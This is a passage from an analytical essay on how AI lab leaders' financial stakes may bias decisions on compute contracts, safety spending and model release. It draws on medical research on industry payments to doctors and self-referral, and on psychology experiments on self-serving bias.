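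### Buying compute from a company the leader partly owns

Suppose a chief executive has no stake in the lab but owns 30% of an energy company worth $5 billion, a position broadly like Altman's with Helion. A contract to power the lab's data centers would add $1 billion to the energy company's value and $300 million to his wealth. If the lab pays $100 million more than another supplier would charge, the overpayment costs him nothing and could earn him another $30 million. If he considered only money, he would favor the contract at any price the lab could afford.

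Both of a leader's ownership shares matter in a compute deal because the gain and the loss fall on different companies. Suppose he owns 30% of the supplier and 1.4% of the lab. If the lab overpays by $100 million, he gains $30 million through the supplier and loses $1.4 million through the lab, leaving him $28.6 million ahead. He would lose money only if he owned a larger share of the lab than of the supplier. A board reviewing the deal therefore needs to know both percentages.

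Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so a 1% price difference across all of them would come to $8 billion.

The contract affects safety after the lab has signed it. If it costs $3 billion a month, delaying a new model by three months means the lab must find $9 billion without revenue from that model. Whoever decides on release will feel that pressure, even a successor with no money at stake. If an accident later destroyed the lab, the original chief executive would lose the value that the contract had added, but the energy company could sell its power to somebody else.

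### Paying for safety work

Safety work has a definite cost now and reduces the chance of a loss later. Suppose $2 billion of additional work would cut the accident risk by 0.1 percentage points. For the lab, the reduction is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is $1 billion less than the work costs. The leader with 1.4% of the lab would be about $14 million worse off on average. Society would avoid an expected loss of $11 billion.

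A leader with logarithmic utility and most of her wealth in the lab would pay for the work, because it cuts the risk by 0.1 points and she needs a cut of only 0.07 points to make it worthwhile. But safety techniques spread to other labs. If rivals copy this one, so that half of the reduction happens at their labs, and her own lab would survive an accident at a rival, then her lab's risk falls by only 0.05 points. In that case she would refuse too, although society benefits just as much.

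Trout expects labs to do too little exploratory safety research because the costs come early and competitors can use the results. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modeled a company that supplies AI to other businesses and found that it may also invest too little in safety, because it does not receive the full benefit.

It is very uncertain how much safety the money buys. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, assumes that a lab starts with 5% of its compute on safety. In its scenario, moving more compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers give up about 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on a hypothetical scenario and do not estimate any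 real lab's risk, but they show how safety spending can be worth a great deal to the public while reducing what the lab has to sell.

### What the model leaves out

A leader with rivals has more to lose by waiting. Suppose early release adds 10% to the lab's value, mostly by winning customers from a competitor. The leader's threshold rises to about 9%, while society's threshold stays near 0.18%, because society is no richer when a customer switches labs. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how much accumulated danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The figure is 0.25% when three labs follow a common rule. It rises to 0.75% when each lab decides alone and counts only its own share of the danger, and to 8.3% when the labs also compete for a commercial prize. Gan chose the strength of that competition to produce an assumed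 racing speed, so the 8.3% figure partly reflects that assumption. The common rule still ignores losses to people outside the labs.

Concern for her reputation could make a leader more careful than her shares do, since being known for a disaster would harm her beyond any financial loss. Investors care about reputation too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. But leaders can also win admiration by releasing first. A serious accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careful lab pays for precautions that partly protect its competitors.

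The law can give a leader duties that go beyond their financial interest as a shareholder. For example, Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation would extend to people like those who bear the $10 trillion of harm. Liability rules can also work better than the earlier example suggests. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, and Shavell showed that this can give even a company that could not pay for all the damage enough reason to take proper care. Courts would first have to decide what proper care means for a frontier model.

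The leader's beliefs may matter most, because she acts on the risk she perceives. A leader with a threshold of 0.7% will release a model with a true accident risk of 1% if she thinks the risk is 0.5%. Trout describes overconfidence as common among founders in young industries, and notes that some AI leaders appear to believe that whoever wins the race will decide humanity's future. A leader who thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win could accept a high risk without considering her shares. In this model of her decision, her estimate of the risk also doesn't depend on her money, although a stake worth billions may make a low estimate easier to believe.

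## How far financial ties shift judgment: the evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how much a stake in an AI lab lowers a leader's estimate of the risk. Medical researchers have measured a similar effect for decades, and their data improved greatly in 2013, when a US law began requiring drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors. Researchers can now match those payments to each doctor's prescriptions for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people.

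The ideal test would be to pay randomly chosen doctors and compare their decisions with those of other doctors. *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies of drug company information and found only two randomized trials, neither of which tested ordinary marketing. In one, a British health authority told the sales representatives what to say, and in the other, a Canadian university had trained them to teach from the evidence. The rest of the research compares doctors who took money with doctors who did not, or follows the same doctors over time. Studies that follow the same doctors deserve more weight, because drug companies do not choose doctors at random, so those who took money may already have differed from those who did not.

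### Meals and fees

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) studied 279,669 doctors who prescribed from four common groups of drugs. Some had accepted a meal, typically worth less than $20, from a company promoting the leading brand in one of the groups. Doctors who accepted a single meal had higher odds of prescribing that brand over its competitors than doctors who accepted none. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug, 52% and 70% higher for two blood pressure drugs, and 118% higher for an antidepressant. The antidepressant accounted for only 0.6% of prescriptions in its group, so the higher odds would raise its share to about 1.3%.

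DeJong and colleagues describe their finding as an association, not a cause. Their payment records ran from August to December 2013, but their prescription data covered the whole year, so some of the prescriptions must have come before the meal.

Most studies find that doctors paid by drug companies prescribe more. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues reviewed 36 such studies in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (2020). According to Physician's Weekly (2020), 30 found more prescribing by paid doctors in every analysis, six had mixed results, and none found no association at all. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) adds that the timing and size of payments were both consistent with a causal effect. On painkillers, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions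 with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) found 38 comparisons in which doctors with industry contact prescribed or spent more. In another six comparisons, prescribing tended to fall under restrictions on marketing.

Most of these studies share a weakness, so their agreement is less convincing. Companies tend to pay doctors who already prescribe the kind of drug they sell. For example, a salesperson for a cholesterol drug has little reason to buy lunch for a doctor who never treats high cholesterol.

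In *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (2018), Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues examined six expensive drugs with cheaper alternatives that work about as well. One was Vimovo, a pill that combines two older drugs. Sixty tablets had a list price of $2,259, compared with about $231 for 60 tablets of each ingredient. Doctors who had taken money from Vimovo's maker had about six times the odds of prescribing it, even after the researchers adjusted for specialty and how much the doctors prescribed. That adjustment made the apparent effects in the study much smaller, and accounting for differences the researchers could not observe might shrink them further.

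Following the same doctor over time removes much of this problem, since a doctor who has always preferred a drug will prefer it both before and after a payment. Carey, Lieber and Miller did this in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (2021). Before the payments, paid and unpaid doctors had similar prescribing trends. In the months just after a payment, the paid doctors prescribed about 4% more of the company's drug.

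Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, used a similar method to study three new blood thinners. A meal raised a doctor's prescribing of the drug by about 5%. Over three years, payments of all kinds raised prescriptions of the three drugs by 23%.

About a quarter of that increase came from doctors' colleagues. Fewer than 1% of doctors received large fees for speaking or consulting, usually more than $2,000 at a time. After such a fee, each colleague who shared patients with the paid doctor also prescribed about 2% more of the drug. The effect on the paid doctor was about 20 times the effect on each colleague, but a paid doctor had more than 60 colleagues on average, so their combined effect was larger. The colleagues' response is also some of the better evidence that the payments cause the change, because the company had not picked the colleagues.

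An effect of 4% or 5% per payment probably understates the effect of a long relationship. Agha and Zeltzer cite a study by Grennan and colleagues (2018) that put the cumulative effect on cholesterol drugs at 73%. But that study compared places where hospitals banned promotional meals with places where they didn't, and those places may differ in other ways.

### Whether patients get worse care

Switching patients from one cholesterol drug to a similar one may waste money without harming them. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) looked for more serious effects in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, using Medicare records to study four situations in which guidelines advise against a drug or a cheaper one works as well. The payments were again small, with medians between $60 and $156 over a year.

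The table gives the percentage-point difference in how often patients received the questionable drug. The third column compares doctors who had taken money from the drug's maker in the past year with doctors who had not. The last column compares the same doctors at times with and without a recent payment.

| Questionable treatment | Patients | Paid doctors compared with unpaid doctors | Same doctor, with and without a recent payment (95% confidence interval) |
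|---|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, a bone drug, at a stage of prostate cancer where guidelines advise against it | 9,799 | +18.0 | +7.4 (2.5 to 12.2) |
| Drugs that boost white blood cells, with chemotherapy that carries a low risk of infection | 271,485 | +5.5 | +0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) |
| Nab-paclitaxel instead of the cheaper paclitaxel | 86,394 | +7.8 | +1.7 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| A brand-name drug instead of a cheaper equivalent | 13,386 | −4.8 | +1.2 (−6.0 to 8.5) |

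Much of the gap between paid and unpaid doctors seems to reflect differences between doctors who take money and those who don't. When doctors are compared only with themselves, the difference for denosumab falls by more than half, and two of the four differences could be zero. The remaining difference for denosumab is still serious because the drug can cause a fatal drop in blood calcium or kill bone in the jaw. The researchers did not measure whether any patients were harmed, and they do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

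The figures in the last column may also be too low. If years of payments have already made a doctor a heavy prescriber of a drug, one more lunch will change little, and this method treats the earlier influence as a trait of the doctor.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the results were uneven because promotion has less influence where recommendations are clear, an explanation that is relevant to AI labs. The effect disappeared for the white-cell drugs, which are on a prominent list of treatments to avoid. It was largest for denosumab, for which the main guideline is harder to interpret.

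### Doctors who own the machine

Self-referral, in which doctors send patients to a clinic or machine they partly own, is a closer parallel to holding a stake in a lab. US law generally forbids this for Medicare patients, but an exception let urologists own equipment for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), an expensive treatment for prostate cancer. Experts have not agreed on the best treatment for cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate. Surgery, implanted radioactive seeds and IMRT are often equally appropriate but have different side effects, so urologists have plenty of discretion.

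Jean Mitchell, a Georgetown University health economist (not the Mitchell of the cancer drug study), compared 35 urology groups that acquired intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) services between 2005 and 2010 with 35 similar groups that did not. The ASCO Post's *Urologist Ownership of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Services Significantly Increases Use of Treatment* reports that the new owners' use of IMRT rose from 13.1% of patients before the acquisition to 32.3% afterward. In the other groups, it rose from 14.3% to 15.6%. After statistical adjustment, ownership was associated with an increase of 16.4 percentage points.

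The owners mostly used IMRT in place of other treatments. Their use of radioactive seeds fell from 18.6% of patients to 5.6%, and hormone treatment fell by about half, while the share of men they only monitored stayed at about 27%. A second analysis compared 11 groups of owners with urologists employed at 11 leading cancer centers. The owners' use of IMRT rose from 9% to 42%, but monitoring also fell, from 33.9% to 27.6%, so they probably treated some men whom they would earlier have only monitored. Neither figure changed significantly at the cancer centers.

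NEJM Journal Watch pointed out that Jean Mitchell had not assessed whether IMRT was the right treatment for these patients, or allowed for patients who prefer to get all their care in one place. The American Society for Radiation Oncology, whose members can lose business when urologists buy their own machines, paid for Mitchell's study. A urologists' association, which also had a financial stake in the findings, called the data flawed (Imaging Technology News, 2013).

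The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had no such interest and found much the same. GAO's *Medicare* (2013) followed doctors who began to self-refer in 2008 or 2009. They sent 37.0% of the patients they diagnosed in 2007 for IMRT, and 54.2% of those they diagnosed in 2009. Among doctors who never self-referred, the share rose from 31.4% to 33.1%. Among those who self-referred throughout, it fell from 55.7% to 52.9%, so the new self-referrers reached a similar rate within about two years. Patients' age, health and location did not explain the differences. GAO concluded that financial incentives were "likely a major factor".

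A urologist might buy a machine because he believes in the treatment, and that belief would explain both the purchase and the referrals. Having the machine in the building also makes treatment more convenient, and defenders of self-referral told GAO that it improves coordination between doctors. GAO's figures weakly suggest that convenience is not the only cause. All the growth among self-referring groups came from those made up mainly of urologists and cancer specialists, although convenience should also have helped groups with many specialties. But that growth may have occurred because more urology groups bought machines.

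GAO also examined laboratory tests on tissue samples. Mondaq's *GAO Examines Self Referral of Anatomic Pathology IMRT Services* reports that self-referring doctors ordered more of these tests on average, even after GAO adjusted for geography and patient differences.

Ownership seems to have a much larger effect than gifts. A meal raised prescribing by about 5%, while buying the machine for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) more than doubled use of the treatment in one study and raised it by almost half in the other. An owner earns money from every referral and has to pay for the machine whether or not anyone uses it. A lab with a long compute contract has a similar fixed cost to cover.

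### Trials, guidelines and expert advice

Lab leaders also judge the evidence about their own product, which makes them similar to researchers who run drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence. Studies sponsored by a drug or device maker were 27% more likely than other studies to report favorable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions.

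The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of scientific method, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. Any bias must therefore come from something those checks don't cover, such as choosing a weak competitor to test against or deciding which results to publish. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. An AI lab's safety testing could likewise follow every written procedure and still favor release because of which tests the lab chose to run.

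*Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn et al., 2017) examined the lead researchers, rather than the sponsors, of 195 drug trials published in 2013. Of the trials whose lead researchers had financial ties to the drug's maker, 78% had positive results, compared with 52% of the rest. The difference remained after accounting for who had funded the trial. Most of these ties were fees, and only about a tenth of the researchers owned stock, so the study is better evidence about consultants than about owners. Part of the difference may also arise because companies seek out researchers with a record of successful trials.

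The evidence is weaker for expert advice. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations*, Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) reviewed clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and literature reviews. Across all four, documents whose authors had conflicts were 26% more likely to favor the drug or device. The estimates were also 26% for guidelines alone and 20% for committee reports, but neither was precise enough to rule out no effect. These two types of document are also the most similar to a lab's safety review, since a group writes them under formal rules.

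### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. The trial was meant to test safety, and he did not expect it to cure him. On 13 September doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working gene. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

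James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company called Genovo, which helped fund the institute and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university each owned part of Genovo, so the university had an institutional conflict of interest. The university had reviewed the arrangement, and the consent form told patients that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

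The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates US drug trials, found that the team had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. It also found that earlier patients had suffered serious side effects that should have led the team to stop and consult the agency, but that the team had not reported them promptly. Both times, the team decided to carry on despite a warning sign. In that respect, the case resembles the release of an AI model more than a prescription does.

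Nobody proved that Wilson's shares affected these decisions. He denied that money had influenced him, and another researcher, the surgeon Steven Raper, led the trial and gave the treatment. The researchers disputed some of the FDA's findings. Gelsinger's family sued and settled privately in 2000. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital together paid about $1 million to settle the federal government's civil claims, and Wilson accepted limits on his research with human subjects. None of them admitted wrongdoing. A scientist who badly wanted to be first with a working gene therapy might have made the same choices without owning any shares. But because Wilson owned shares, no later investigation could rule out that they had affected his decisions.

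### The argument that the harm is overstated

Lisa Rosenbaum, a cardiologist and correspondent for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in three essays in the journal in 2015, ending with *Beyond Moral Outrage*, that medicine had become too suspicious of industry. She thought that a few scandals had shaped people's views more than careful evidence had, and that researchers had shown changes in prescribing without showing harm to patients. She also argued that new treatments depend on doctors and companies working together, and that hardly anyone counts the loss to patients if rules or stigma drive knowledgeable people away from that work or off expert panels.

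Three former editors of the journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the *BMJ* with *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* (2015). They objected that the essays failed to distinguish research collaboration, which can be valuable, from payments to people whose job is to give independent judgment. A judge may not hear a case in which she has a financial interest, and people don't generally take that rule as an insult to judges. On this view, critics can ask for someone else to decide without showing that a particular doctor was biased.

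Rosenbaum was right about the gap in the evidence. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* (Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues, 2017) included 19 studies, none of which measured patients' health. Some of the best later work found modest harm or none. Carey, Lieber and Miller reported that doctors chose slightly less effective drugs after a payment, but the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. Doctors who had taken payments also switched patients to generics as quickly as other doctors once a patent expired.

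The evidence gives less support to the common defense that drug companies educate doctors. If education were the main effect, paid doctors should follow guidelines more closely. Agha and Zeltzer found no such improvement among paid doctors or their colleagues, and prescriptions rose even for patients who should not have had the drugs. Mitchell and colleagues studied four questionable cancer drugs and found more use of two and no clear reduction in any.

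Rosenbaum's point about expertise applies strongly to AI labs. Many of the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it and own its shares. Excluding all of them from the safety review would remove much of the knowledge it needs. The former editors' distinction helps here, because these employees can supply test results and technical advice without having the final say on release.

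### What carries over to AI labs

The urology studies apply most directly to buying compute. A chief executive who signs a power contract with a company he partly owns is much like a urologist who sends a patient to his own machine. Each has several acceptable options and profits from one of them, while somebody else pays. A board should expect some bias in such a deal even if the executive is honest.

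Release decisions are further from anything in the medical evidence, most obviously in the amount of money involved. Perlis and Perlis (2016), in *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing*, found that doctors who took more from industry had higher prescribing costs per patient in all 12 specialties they examined. An Anthropic co-founder's shares, about $20 billion at the listing price, are worth roughly a billion times as much as a $20 lunch, which probably means more bias. But nobody can extrapolate how much more from payments that were mostly a few hundred dollars or less. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that a lunch may influence doctors mainly through the sales talk that comes with it, in which case the effect would not grow in proportion to the money.

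Doctors also seldom lose their savings when a drug they prescribed turns out badly, so the medical evidence cannot show how much the fear of financial ruin restrains a founder. It is a better guide to founders' decisions about harms that the lab would survive, such as a wave of fraud.

Lab decisions are also rare, and groups prepare them. A doctor can write a prescription in a minute without anyone checking it, but a lab tests a major model at length and several people review the results. This should reduce bias if some of the reviewers have no money at stake. If they all own shares in the lab, they may all be biased in the same direction, and the blood thinner study suggests that even doctors who received no payment can follow colleagues who did. Bias is also much harder to detect when there are few decisions. GAO could compare thousands of referrals before and after doctors bought a machine,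 while a lab might release only a few major models in a year, each different from the last.

Financial ties probably bias judgment more where there is no agreed standard. Payments had no detectable effect where doctors had a well-known guideline against using a drug, but ownership had a large effect where several treatments were equally acceptable. There is no comparable guideline for how much testing a frontier model needs, and most safety frameworks leave that to judgment.

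Founders' earlier beliefs also make money look more important than it is. People who start AI labs generally thought the technology was worth building before they had a stake in it. If leaders with large stakes turn out to be more optimistic about safety than outsiders, some of that difference would exist without the shares, just as much of the gap between paid and unpaid cancer doctors existed without a recent payment. A fairer test would be whether a leader's views changed as their stake grew. Even this would not be conclusive, because leaders also learn more about their models over the same years.

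A modest bias would change only close decisions. Suppose a leader will release a model if she estimates the accident risk at below 0.7%, and a careful person with no stake would estimate it at 0.8%. If owning shares leads her to lower that estimate by 5%, she gets 0.76% and still waits. If it leads her to lower the estimate by 15%, she gets 0.68% and releases the model. If the careful estimate were 3%, neither amount of bias would change her decision.

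## Why people with a conflict rarely notice its effect

If a leader's shares led her to estimate an accident risk at 0.68% instead of 0.8%, she would probably not notice their influence. She would not be lying, because she would believe her estimate. Psychologists call this self-serving bias, the tendency to judge what is true or fair in one's own favor while believing oneself impartial.

### How an honest judgment goes wrong

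The bias can start with the choice of evidence. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to list as comparable the districts that supported its case. Some of this may have been tactical, since negotiators have reason to overstate their case even to a researcher.

People also weigh evidence unequally once they have it. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of how people ask "Can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one. Few findings in a young science are beyond dispute, so people who apply these tests will accept most welcome claims and reject most unwelcome ones.

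Memory can then make the imbalance worse, because people recall arguments they have already made for a conclusion more easily than arguments against it. When the board asks the leader for her estimate, she answers sincerely and says nothing false, but she bases her answer on the lopsided evidence she remembers.

Moore and Loewenstein think a conflict's effect is hard to notice because self-interest works automatically, much as vision does, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. They don't claim that every conflict works this way. The findings of the experiments below can be right even if this theory is wrong.

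### Mock lawsuits

In a well-known series of experiments, pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had the same file. Before negotiating, each guessed how much a judge who had read the file had awarded. In one version, students earned a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the judge's figure, according to the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006).

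*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that when students guessed a judge's award, the guesses of those playing plaintiffs were on average almost twice those of students playing defendants, although the students had a small reason to be accurate and no reason to exaggerate. The judge had awarded $30,560.

The researchers also varied when students learned which side they were on. Pairs who found out before reading the file settled less often than pairs who found out afterward. This suggests that much of the bias arises while people read the evidence, and that an estimate is harder to bias once someone has formed it impartially.

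Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this comparison in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again less common when people knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller. They call their replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well the data fit each hypothesis, mostly favored no effect. The original experiment is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias.

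Babcock and colleagues also tested a way to reduce this bias, using 98 business students in 49 pairs. In 23 of the pairs, each student had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of the pairs that listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

The students also read in the instructions that judges often rule less favorably than disputants expect, so some may have just taken the hint. But in earlier work by the same group, telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. A board would probably gain little by sending its executives to a training session on bias.

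Students might be easier to bias than professionals, but Spamann (2024) cites research in which practicing lawyers' predictions about their own cases also favored their side. Lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so some may have already believed in the side they joined.

### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people can argue for one side and then judge impartially. The 112 participants, mostly in their twenties, worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a fictitious company. The agents advised their clients on its price and then gave a valuation that only the experimenters saw.

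For the private valuation, the experimenters asked agents to be as impartial as they could and paid them an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of an expert panel's. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

Paying agents for accuracy therefore did not remove the bias. It may have reduced the bias, but nobody can tell, because every agent was offered the same payment. A payment larger than $3 might have worked better.

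Afterward the agents estimated how much their role had shifted their valuation, and they admitted to much less influence than it actually had. The table also includes a second experiment with another 112 people, in which every agent received a flat fee.

| Average figures | Agents' pay varied | All agents on a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Private valuation, buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
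| Private valuation, sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Actual gap | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap the agents attributed to their roles | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The agents also misjudged their own accuracy. In the flat-fee experiment, 57% bet that their figure was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

Surprisingly, the agents' bias in the first experiment did not differ significantly by how they were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a stake worth billions. The case of the urologists who bought their own radiation machines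 suggests that ownership can matter a great deal.

But the flat-fee agents gave biased valuations even though they gained nothing from them. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe a related experiment in which people took sides in a case that, as far as they knew, a judge had already decided. The participants' own verdicts still favored their side. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" partly because the bias persists after people leave the role and no longer have a reason to favor anyone. At an AI lab, an employee who owns no shares but has spent months preparing a launch may have a similar bias. Selling a leader's shares would not remove any bias that comes from the leader's role.

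The agents had just defended a price to their clients, so they may have wanted to look consistent. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel this pressure even more. A chief executive who has publicly announced a launch date is in much the same position.

Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The cases were hypothetical, and no auditor risked a lawsuit. But these auditors had unusually good reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent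 form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

### Doctors who trust themselves more than their colleagues

Steinman and colleagues (2001) surveyed 105 trainee doctors at a US university about gifts from drug companies. Of these, 61% believed that gifts did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed the same of other doctors (as summarized in Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach, 2017, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*).

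The trainees can't all be less susceptible than their peers, but some doctors may really be immune, so these answers do not strictly contradict each other. The survey also did not check anyone's prescriptions. Other surveys have found the same pattern. Of 1,038 German medical students, about 25% thought gifts would influence their own future prescribing, and 45% thought gifts would influence their classmates'.

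Receiving more gifts does not seem to make doctors more wary. In a Canadian survey of 105 trainee psychiatrists, those who had received more money and promotional items were more likely to believe that talking to sales representatives did not affect them. Perhaps accepting gifts led them to defend the practice, or perhaps those who felt immune saw no reason to refuse. However, about 62% of 81 doctors in an Indian hospital said that sales representatives affected their prescribing, as did nearly half of 90 doctors in Ethiopia.

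### Past sacrifice as a justification

People who know that accepting something is questionable can still find reasons why they deserve it. Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested this in *Effect of Reminders of Personal Sacrifice and Suggested Rationalizations on Residents' Self-Reported Willingness to Accept Gifts*. Their online survey randomly assigned 301 trainee doctors in pediatrics and family medicine to one of three versions.

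In the control version, 60 doctors answered questions about industry gifts first, and 21.7% found the gifts acceptable. Another 120 first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made during their training, and 47.5% of them found the gifts acceptable. The remaining 121 answered the questions about sacrifices and also read a suggestion that such hardships might justify taking gifts. Most of them rejected that argument, yet 60.3% found the gifts acceptable.

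Random assignment makes it likely that the reminders caused the difference. But the trial measured only the doctors' opinions of gifts, not whether they would accept one or whether gifts would affect their medical judgment. Applying the result to AI labs goes beyond the evidence in both respects. A founder who took a low salary for years, or who has pledged most of her shares to charity, might plausibly feel that she has earned some trust about her other financial interests, but the trial did not test this.

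### A release meeting

Suppose a lab's leaders are deciding whether to release a model. Their safety framework requires "sufficient" safeguards if the model gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, but gives no figure for what is sufficient. In a harmless substitute task, novices using the model completed five of ten steps on average, compared with four for novices using a search engine, a difference that could be due to chance. A filter blocked 97% of dangerous requests in testing. A rival plans to launch a similar model in five days, and all the leaders own shares in the lab.

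The head of product asks whether the testers scored the task too generously. The question is fair, so the team repeats the test overnight. The gap almost disappears, and the group accepts the new result. If the first result had been reassuring, probably nobody would have asked for a second test.

This can matter a lot. Suppose the test correctly flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, so that 20% of dangerous models pass. If the lab repeats the test after every alarming result and accepts a reassuring second one, the share that pass is

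20% + (80% × 20%) = 36%

The policy nearly doubles the chance of clearing a dangerous model, although nobody has altered a result. The lab could avoid this by deciding beforehand how many times to run the test and how to combine the results.

The group next discusses the filter. Everyone saw the 97% figure before anyone defined "sufficient", which makes it easy to conclude that 97% is enough. The head of safety points out that the filter would let through 300 of every 10,000 dangerous requests. The chief executive answers that hardly any of the people making them could act on what they learned. Both may be right. The framework does not specify which point should count for more, so each person has to decide, and each would gain from agreeing with the chief executive.

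People in the room can also argue that waiting would protect nobody, because the rival will release a similar model on Tuesday anyway. That holds only if the rival's model is about as dangerous and its safeguards are no better, and nobody in the room has tested either. The deadline also leaves less time for second thoughts. Moore and Loewenstein cite an experiment in which people memorizing a seven-digit number were more likely to choose cake over fruit salad than people memorizing two digits. Choosing a dessert is very different from assessing a weapon risk, but it is reasonable to worry about tired people making a close decision in a hurry.

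The group approves the release. The minutes record that a repeat test found no meaningful increase in risk and that the safeguards are sufficient, and everyone present believes this. Six months later, the chief executive may remember the repeat test better than the first one.

The decision could still be correct. The head of safety could also be biased in the other direction, because her job is to find dangers and the experiments suggest that a role alone can shift judgment. Asking everyone to write down the best reasons against their own view before the discussion might help, as it helped the mock litigants. But the litigants had very little money at stake and were guessing a figure that a judge had already set. The leaders have much more money at stake, and their question has no answer that someone has already settled.

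### Sincerity, character and a sense of mission

If the chief executive later says that she weighed the evidence fairly, she probably believes it. An unbiased leader would say the same thing just as confidently, so her statement does little to help a director judge whether she was biased, and her denial is not evidence that she was.

Good character is better evidence against corruption than against bias. An honest leader will not hide a test result or take a bribe, but she may still ask for a test to be repeated only when the result is bad. People often confuse an accusation of bias with one of corruption. In 2004, the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia refused to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, a friend who had recently given him a flight to a duck-hunting trip. Scalia scoffed at the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap". Moore and colleagues point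 out that the friendship could have influenced him without a bribe and without his noticing.

Character can also change gradually. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often do not realize how far conflicts have compromised them. Moore and Loewenstein suggest that lapses tend to begin with small decisions where the principles are unclear, and that people then continue to avoid admitting the earlier decisions were wrong. For example, a lab leader who released the last model with a 97% filter would find it awkward to call 97% insufficient now.

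A sense of mission may make a leader look harder for dangers, but it may also keep her from noticing a financial conflict. If she believes that the world will be safer with her lab in front, she will see releasing a model as good for safety as well as for her own finances, so she may never feel tempted to put money before safety.

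## Looking for signs of bias in a lab's safety decisions

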